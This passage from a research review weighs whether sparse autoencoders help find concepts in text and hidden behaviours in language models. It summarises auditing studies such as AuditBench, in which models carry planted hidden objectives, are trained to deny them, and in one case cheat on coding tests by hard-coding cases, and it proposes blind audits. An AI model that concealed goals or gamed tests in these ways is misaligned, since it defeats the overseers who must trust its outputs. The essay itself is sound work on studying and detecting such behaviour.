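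HypotheSAEs had a smaller advantage on restaurant reviews, where HypoGeniC's hypotheses together explained slightly more of the variation in ratings (78 per cent against 76). But some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the dining experience, just restate a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

The team also marked encyclopedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether each method could identify the topics without being told them. HypotheSAEs recovered two of the five exactly. Its hypotheses for the other three were slightly too broad or too narrow, such as roads in New York State instead of roads across the north-eastern United States. Across three such datasets and three measures, it scored best in eight of nine comparisons.

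Some hypotheses went beyond earlier research. Economists had already listed 300 short phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. HypotheSAEs generated 100 hypotheses from the same speeches, of which 33 were significant. Of those 33, 28 still predicted the speaker's party after the researchers controlled for those 300 phrases.

This is strong evidence that SAEs can help researchers find patterns in text. It is weak evidence about how a language model works, because the SAE described embeddings of the texts and nobody examined the model's computation. The hypotheses are also only associations. For example, a phrase might predict a speaker's party only because one party spoke more often about a particular bill. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by making the selection step account for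 other variables that the researcher names. In economics, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE already trained on other text and tests many of its concepts together.

### Comparing collections of text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to analyse text without needing an outcome to predict. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, also signed DeepMind's announcement that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

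They pass each document through Llama 3.3 70B, record the highest activation of each of 65,536 latents, and treat the result as a list of the concepts in the document. The documents can come from any source, including a model that has no SAE of its own. To compare two collections, they look for latents that are active in many more documents from one than from the other.

They used this to compare Grok-4's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of nine other models. One of the main differences was that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often. A language model then checked every answer for this behaviour and found it 20 percentage points more common in Grok-4's. In several such comparisons, the SAE's hypotheses identified larger differences than hypotheses from a language model that read the answers directly, and the direct method cost two to eight times as much. The measure somewhat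 favours the SAE method, which chose latents by differences in frequency and was then scored on the same thing. The SAE method also relied on a language model to rewrite 200 descriptions and summarise them.

To compare how well an SAE method and a language model find unexpected correlations, Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the patterns, but the language model, when given the texts, found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

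In their most complete example, they searched 10,000 training examples for the open model Tulu-3 and found that mathematical prompts were correlated with latents for hope in the responses. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the responses. The researchers then generated new prompts and confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to write the sentence too. It did so most often when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for programming questions. A similar model without this training never used the sentence.

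The language-model baseline missed the correlation, but it was the only alternative reported for this case. Counting repeated phrases would be an obvious addition, since the responses contain the sentence word for word. The experiment on Tulu-3 itself is much better evidence than the latents alone that the habit is real.

SAEs have also beaten other unsupervised methods on images. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a vision model without labels, then checked how well the best latent for each object or material matched human labels. Average precision was 0.22 for the SAE, 0.09 for principal components and 0.03 for clustering. The SAE had 16,384 latents, far more than the number of principal components, which gave it more chances of a good match. This advantage can't explain its lead over clustering,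 which also used 16,384 clusters. In another test, a simple ranking of latents identified traits that biologists already use to tell similar butterfly subspecies apart. Beattie and colleagues describe these results as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

### Faults in datasets

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found SAEs useful for spotting a flaw in their data while studying harmful requests. One of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have done well by looking at punctuation. The team doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

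*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* suggests that simpler methods might also reveal dataset flaws that nobody was looking for. In a dataset of human and machine-written text, the researchers found a latent that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text. It too was most active on punctuation, so inspecting the classifier this way would have revealed the same flaw.

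They also studied CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels. Logistic regression again helped find many of the same labelling mistakes.

According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the latent's one advantage was that it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that the vote judged mislabelled. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression probably did worse on the mislabelled sentences because a classifier trained on thousands of numbers can learn the labellers' mistakes, which a single latent with one threshold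 mostly cannot do.

SAEs are still more convenient for this work. Descriptions of many latents are already public, and a list of latents can reveal several separate faults, whereas a probe gives one direction that may mix them together. The advantage is in speed and effort, but neither study measured how much time it saved.

### Looking for something inside a model

For AI safety, it matters more whether SAEs can reveal what a model is doing. The main example in *Position* is Anthropic's 2025 study of the "biology" of a language model, which used transcoders. These are close relatives of SAEs that predict a later layer's output instead of reconstructing their own input.

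In one case, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme before writing the second. For the sum 36 + 59, one unit represented a final digit of 5 and another a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and the two combined to give 95. Researchers could hardly have listed these concepts in advance. The team also confirmed the rhyming account by intervening on the model, which is stronger evidence than descriptions alone. But these were a few chosen cases, and the team did not compare its method with another way of finding the same mechanisms.

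In a more direct test, an auditing game, Marks and others gave teams a language model with a hidden objective and asked them to identify that objective. SAE-based techniques at first seemed to be the best available, but Marks later reported that semantic search of the model's training data was a good baseline. Semantic search ranks texts by how closely their meaning matches a query.

Semantic search requires access to the training data and some idea of what to look for, though an investigator can try many queries with little compute. Using an SAE requires access to the model's activations and a lot of compute up front to train it. An outside auditor might not have access to the training data or the activations, while the model's developer would normally have both and could start with semantic search.

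The uses developers report fit this picture of SAEs as one exploratory tool among several. DeepMind's team still expected SAEs to help with unexplained failures. It noted that an SAE on a small model can reveal faults in data intended for a larger one, because the faults are in the data rather than the model.

### Cases that do not fit

Whether a concept is known in advance doesn't fully predict whether SAEs will help. Rakuten knew which personal details it wanted to detect, and SAE probes still found more of them than other probes did. *Position* acknowledges a growing number of positive results with known concepts, including removing concepts from image generators.

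Retrieval is another exception. Jiang and colleagues let users search for texts with a stated property, such as a model being stuck in a repetitive loop, so the concept is known in advance. Their method selects latents whose descriptions match the query and ranks documents by how active those latents are. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, it usually matched or outperformed ordinary embeddings, even when a language model had expanded the queries given to the embeddings. Ordinary embeddings tended to return documents about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned documents that contained one. The SAE did best on text similar to its training data. Combining it with the strongest baseline worked better than either alone.

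The punctuation fault and the hidden objective are also exceptions, because both were unknown at the start and simpler methods helped to find them.

The availability of labels explains these cases better than whether the user can name the concept. In the probing studies where SAEs did badly, labelled examples were usually available, and a linear probe could use them directly. In retrieval, the user can name the property but has no examples of it. In hypothesis generation, the labels describe the outcome, not the concept. Rakuten had labels, but only for artificial messages that differed from the real ones. On this account, SAEs are most promising when suitable labels are missing and would be expensive to produce. That advantage could shrink as language models become cheaper and better at labelling text.

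### Chosen examples and strong baselines

Critics complained early on that SAE research relied on attractive examples. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) reviewed Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet against ten predictions he had made before it appeared. He judged that it achieved the first three, including proofs of concept for useful tasks, but none of the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods could. He wanted practical tasks and comparisons with baselines instead of "cherry-picked proofs of concept", though he did not think SAE research was misguided.

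The work on hypothesis generation largely answers this complaint, because it used three rival methods, fixed measures and held-out data. The Tulu-3 case and the study of the rhyming couplet answer it less well. In both, the researchers' tests showed that the findings were real, but not that an investigator with the same time and budget would have missed them without an SAE.

Commenters on DeepMind's post disagree about what to conclude when a simple baseline turns out to work. Marks draws two separate lessons. The SAE's success was less impressive than it seemed, so it is weaker evidence for SAEs. The problem was also easier than it seemed, so there may be less need for interpretability of any kind.

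Marks thinks the weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. Semantic search doesn't look inside the model, so its success in the auditing game is almost entirely evidence against the need for interpretability. The researchers found the punctuation fault by examining what a classifier responded to, which is arguably interpretability, so that result favors another interpretability method over SAEs. If they had used the same classifier only to sort texts, Marks would not count it as interpretability.

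Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, mostly agreed. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but also thought SAEs had delivered too little for the effort researchers had put into them. Nanda said most of the attractive applications of SAEs were in discovery, and leaned towards making discovery a central focus of the field. Marks put less weight on it, estimating that about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated.

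Another respondent compared SAEs to clustering, which is useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but often divides it in inconvenient ways. Once the first look has produced a hypothesis, a supervised method will probably test it better. The respondent accepted that methods without access to a model's internals can answer many questions about its behaviour today, but thought this might change.

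The distinction matters most to funders, who might spend less on interpretability overall if semantic search suffices, but reduce only their spending on SAEs if inspecting a linear probe suffices.

### Whether the retreat went too far

Garriga-Alonso, who also worked on SynthSAEBench, argues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that researchers who now dismiss SAEs are overcorrecting. He admits that SAEs did not help his own interpretability research, which was on networks small enough to analyse by hand. But he considers them the best attempt so far to separate out the concepts a language model uses, and believes nobody can fully understand such a model without finding those concepts.

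He points out that many latents are interpretable, though many others are not, and that in standard tests many simple concepts have a latent that predicts them well. He also thinks critics have misread the finding that auto-interp scores are similar for trained and random language models. He takes it mainly as evidence that automated descriptions are still poor, and he expects them to improve as the models that write them improve.

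He argues that poor reconstruction is less of an obstacle than it appears, because researchers can include the SAE's error as a separate part of any circuit they study. If removing the error barely changes the behaviour, the latents probably contain what matters for it, whereas a large change means the researchers' account is incomplete. This helps when explaining one behaviour, since an SAE can miss much of what a model represents and still capture the relevant part. The test doesn't show that the descriptions of the latents are correct.

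His hopes for better SAEs are more speculative. He suggests using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, training that choice with reinforcement learning, or replacing the assumption that each concept is a direction. He presents no results for these ideas.

Garriga-Alonso and DeepMind's team disagree partly because their goals differ. Garriga-Alonso wants a full account of how language models think, so he believes a flawed method may be worth years of work if nothing better exists. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind doubt that a single true set of concepts exists, and judge SAEs by what they allow people to do now. They too called for research on the method's basic faults. The evidence from discovery tasks shows that dismissing SAEs altogether would be a mistake, at least for exploring large collections of text. The case for using them to find unexpected behaviour inside a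 model is weaker, because it still rests on a few examples, and a method that needs far fewer resources also did well in the auditing game.

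## Results that would settle the dispute

People disagree about SAEs partly over facts and partly over what they want an SAE to do. Experiments can settle only the factual disagreements, so it helps to separate the two kinds of disagreement before designing experiments.

### The points in dispute

Which tasks count depends mainly on what someone wants to use SAEs for. A company filtering spam cares about probing, while an auditor looking for a hidden goal cares about discovery. How well SAEs do on each task is a factual question.

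*The information and resources a baseline may use* depend on whose situation the experiment imitates, since a developer usually has more access to the model and its training data than an outside auditor. Once both sides agree on the user, which method works better is a factual question, though the answer may change as new methods appear. For example, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that finetuning on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them, but it leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

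*Whether the flaws can be fixed* is a factual question. One successful design would show that a flaw is fixable, but no number of failed designs would prove that it isn't.

Whether a tool must be faithful to the model depends on its use. A researcher who tests every hypothesis on new data can work with a tool that is often wrong. Someone who wants to show that a model has no hidden goal needs a complete and accurate list of what the model represents. Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough interpretability should already be useful. This raises the factual question of whether more accurate descriptions lead to better results.

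The four experiments below are new proposals. Their thresholds are judgement calls, and both sides should agree on them before anyone sees the results.

### A blind audit of models with planted behaviours

The organisers train a set of language models. Most have one hidden behaviour, such as favouring one country in policy discussions, and a few have none. Every team gets the same time, computing budget and standard tools, including prompting tools and other methods that read activations. Half of the teams also get an SAE with descriptions of its features, and the organisers deduct a share of the compute used to train it from those teams' budgets.

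Teams submit up to three findings per model, each with prompts that should reveal the behaviour. A judge who doesn't know which team wrote a finding runs its prompts on the audited model and on the original model that the organisers finetuned to make it. The judge confirms the finding if the behaviour is clearly more common in the audited model, and otherwise records a false alarm. Confirmed behaviours that nobody planted are counted separately, because finetuning can have side effects.

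The outcome is the SAE teams' lead in the share of planted behaviours they find. SAEs count as helpful if the 95 per cent interval for this lead is entirely above zero and the SAE teams raise at most one extra false alarm per ten models. Defenders of SAEs as discovery tools should predict a lead of about 20 percentage points, since the auditor can't name the behaviour in advance. Sceptics should predict little or no lead. An interval entirely below 20 points would refute the defenders' prediction. If the false-alarm limit is met, an interval from 2 to 18 points would show that SAEs help, but less than their defenders claim.

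Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing version of this experiment in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to activations. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

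SAEs did help in one case. The agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without an SAE and in 8 of 16 with one, because latents related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. Three other tools raised the count to 14 or 15. AuditBench doesn't penalise false alarms, since the agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

The investigator's skill also affects the result. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE showed latents for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gave agents 20 tasks that involve searching for latents, and found that the agents often misread their measurements and had trouble separating a concept from the format of the text. The audit should therefore include human teams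 as well as agents, and let both practise with the tools first.

How the organisers plant a behaviour matters too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models, each with one of three planted biases in medical reasoning. SAE descriptions helped the auditor find a racial bias, but the benefit of tools that use a model's internals varied with the bias. The researchers also used a different method to retrain 80 models from an earlier project. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, tended to become more useful for recovering the planted rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. The organisers should therefore plant each behaviour in several ways and check that the models still work normally.

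Even a well-made planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second language model had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 or less. SAE descriptions did not improve the predictions, and neither did two other tools that describe activations.

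Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as an active concept that the prompt doesn't explain, which an auditor can look for. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely showed how that cause was connected to the behaviour. Marks, who worked on the 2025 auditing game, co-wrote both this study and AuditBench, so these disappointing results don't come only from people who doubted interpretability from the start.

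An important limit of the study is that the predictor only judges a proposed cause and doesn't have to think of one, which is what SAEs are supposed to be good for. The researchers reply that they examined four published cases in which a related tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone, but four cases are too few to settle the point. The audit should therefore include natural behaviours, with teams proposing the causes themselves and the judge testing them by editing prompts.

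### How many behaviours the audit needs

Suppose the SAE teams would find 60 per cent of planted behaviours in the long run and the other teams 40 per cent. If the two groups audit different behaviours, the number each needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, this is 7.84 × 0.48/0.04, or about 95 behaviours per group and 190 in total.

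If both groups audit the same behaviours, the number of behaviours needed depends on how much their findings overlap. Suppose, of every 100 behaviours, both groups find 36, only the SAE teams find 24, only the other teams find 4, and nobody finds the remaining 36. The rates are still 60 and 40 per cent, but the term in square brackets becomes 0.24 + 0.04 − 0.2², or 0.24, and the audit needs about 48 behaviours. If the groups' findings are unrelated, it still needs about 95.

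With 14 behaviours, each audited once by both groups, the margin of error would be about 26 points even with this much overlap, so the audit could easily miss a real 20-point lead. Repeated runs help less than they seem to. AuditBench has 896 runs per tool, or 64 per behaviour. If half of the variation in success comes from differences between behaviours, the effective number of independent runs is

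896 / (1 + 63 × 0.5) ≈ 28

More runs give a better estimate of how a tool performs on these 14 behaviours, but not of how it would perform on others. Likewise, testing on 163 models that share three biases doesn't improve the estimate for other biases.

The audit also needs enough models without a planted behaviour to measure false alarms. If a team raised none on 30 such models, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Human teams probably couldn't audit this many models, so agents would have to audit all of them and people a random sample.

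### Whether faithfulness predicts usefulness

The next experiment tests whether SAEs with more accurate descriptions do better at practical tasks. The researchers train 90 SAEs of several designs on one language model and measure semantic faithfulness as the share of latents that pass all four claims in the benchmark. They then use each SAE for three tasks that depend on descriptions: generating hypotheses, finding documents that match a query, and choosing a latent to steer with. SAE probes, which don't use descriptions, provide a comparison. The analysis has to adjust for sparsity and dictionary size, since these may affect both faithfulness and task results.

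The test measures the correlation between faithfulness and task results. Faithfulness counts as important if the correlation's 95 per cent interval is entirely above 0.3, and as unimportant if it is entirely below. People who think a tool must be faithful to the model should predict an interval above 0.3 for tasks that use descriptions, and a weaker correlation for probes. People who regard SAEs as a kind of clustering should predict an interval below 0.3.

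The earlier study of 90 SAEs found a rank correlation of about 0.3 between interpretability and steering scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.48, so the result is consistent with either view. With the same number of SAEs, a correlation of 0.6 would have an interval from about 0.45 to 0.72.

Noisy scores would make the correlation look weaker than it is. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in the two scores that reflect real differences between SAEs, then

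observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

If the two measures have reliabilities of R₁ = 0.8 and R₂ = 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.38. Researchers therefore need to repeat each measurement and avoid the metrics that Chanin found noisiest.

A correlation could also arise because longer training improves both scores. To test for cause and effect, researchers can keep one SAE fixed and make a growing share of its descriptions slightly wrong, for example by replacing "quantities in recipes" with "measurements". If task results hardly change, the SAE's usefulness does not depend on accurate descriptions.

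### Trained against frozen autoencoders

This experiment compares trained SAEs with all three baselines (frozen encoder, frozen decoder and soft-frozen decoder) on the benchmark's four claims, including the tests with hard negatives. Each baseline gets new descriptions. The experiment measures the share of latents that pass all four claims, which is harder to raise by chance than an auto-interp score.

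Training counts as having found something substantial if the trained SAEs beat every baseline by more than 10 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95 per cent interval. Those who believe SAEs find the model's features should predict a lead of 20 points or more. Those who think the scores mostly reflect efficient use of random directions should predict that the soft-frozen decoder comes within 10 points of the trained SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* accepts the principle that a design that substantially outperformed the baselines would be stronger evidence of real learning.

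Distinguishing a 20-point lead from a 10-point one takes about 750 latents per SAE, drawn equally from the frequency bands, before allowing for differences between training runs. Those differences can be large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the standard deviation of RAVEL scores at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was 0.049 for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.038 for its soft-frozen version. With three runs of each, the average scores would have to differ by about 0.10 for the difference to be reliable. With ten runs of each, a difference of about 0.04 would be enough.

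A defender of SAEs could object that they represent concepts in groups of latents, so tests of single latents miss what they learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by probing with five latents, and the best baseline still scored only 3 to 8 per cent below the trained SAE. The experiment should therefore also test groups of latents and limit every SAE to groups of the same size.

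As in the benchmark, latents that respond to a single word need separate results, because a baseline can pass honestly on those.

### Fixable and lasting faults

To find out which faults are fixable, researchers can run the same tests on successive designs. They would compare a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and the best design available at the time, on three sizes of model from one family. With three random starts, this takes 36 SAEs for one layer of each model. For each fault, the outcome measure is how much of the original shortfall the newest design removes:

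share removed = (newest − oldest) / (reference − oldest)

The reference is the best score available without an SAE, such as a linear probe's accuracy or a supervised dictionary's control score. For sensitivity, the reference could be the pass mark of 0.8. If the ReLU SAE scored 0.50 and the newest design 0.62, the newest design would have closed 40 per cent of the gap between the ReLU SAE and the pass mark.

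A fault counts as fixable if the newest design removes at least half of the shortfall at every model size without worsening any other score by more than 5 points, and as unsolved if it removes less than a quarter at the largest size. People who expect better designs to fix SAEs should predict the first outcome, while those who think the approach itself is wrong should predict the second, or a shortfall that grows with model size.

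Each design needs equally careful tuning. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a design that recovered all the features in an artificial dataset when its settings covered the right range of frequencies, but only 3.9 per cent when they did not.

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a lasting fault by keeping the decoder fixed and replacing the encoder with a slower search for each activation's best sparse code. If the latents become more sensitive, the encoder was the cause. If not, the cause may be the dictionary, the training data or the assumption that each concept has a single direction.

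### What each outcome would support

| Outcome | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SAE teams lead on planted and natural behaviours | SAEs help auditors find unexpected behaviour | Whether the descriptions are true, and whether SAEs help with known concepts |
| SAE teams lead on planted behaviours only | SAEs help reveal what finetuning has added | Whether they help with behaviour from ordinary training |
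| SAE teams find more but raise too many false alarms | SAEs help where checking a lead is cheap | Whether anyone can rely on them where checking is impossible |
| SAEs add nothing, but another tool that reads activations does | Interpretability helps, but current SAEs are the wrong tool | Whether better SAEs would help |
| No tool that reads activations adds anything | Prompting is enough for behaviours like these | Whether it is enough for models that hide their behaviour better |
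| Faithfulness predicts task results | Improving descriptions is a way to make SAEs more useful | Whether SAEs beat the alternatives |
| Faithfulness does not predict task results | An SAE can be useful without being especially true | Whether the descriptions are true |
| Trained SAEs clearly beat frozen ones | Training finds structure that random directions miss | Whether that structure is useful, and whether the model relies on it |
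| Trained SAEs beat fully frozen ones but not soft-frozen ones | Roughly correct directions are enough to pass the tests | Whether more exact directions would matter for other uses |
| Trained and frozen SAEs score about the same | Passing the tests is not evidence of learned features | Whether either kind helps with practical tasks |
| New designs remove most of a fault at every size | That fault is fixable | Whether fixing it makes SAEs more useful |
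| New designs leave most of a fault in place | Those designs don't solve the problem | Whether another design would |

No single row resolves all the disputed questions, and some combinations of results would need a further experiment. If SAE teams won the audit but trained SAEs did no better than frozen ones on the benchmark, the next step would be to give some teams a frozen SAE. If those teams did just as well, the benefit would come from having a long list of suggestions to investigate rather than from what the SAE had learned about the model.

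Both sides could also accept every result and still disagree about whether SAEs are useful. Suppose auditors found 20 per cent more behaviours with SAEs but still missed a third of the behaviours. An auditor might consider that useful, but someone who wanted to prove that a model has no hidden goal would be no closer to doing so.

The results will also become outdated quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their investigator and expect that more capable agents may need less help using their tools. Better agents might learn more from an SAE, or might find the same behaviours by prompting alone. The organisers should therefore keep some of the audited models secret so they can repeat the comparison with later investigators.
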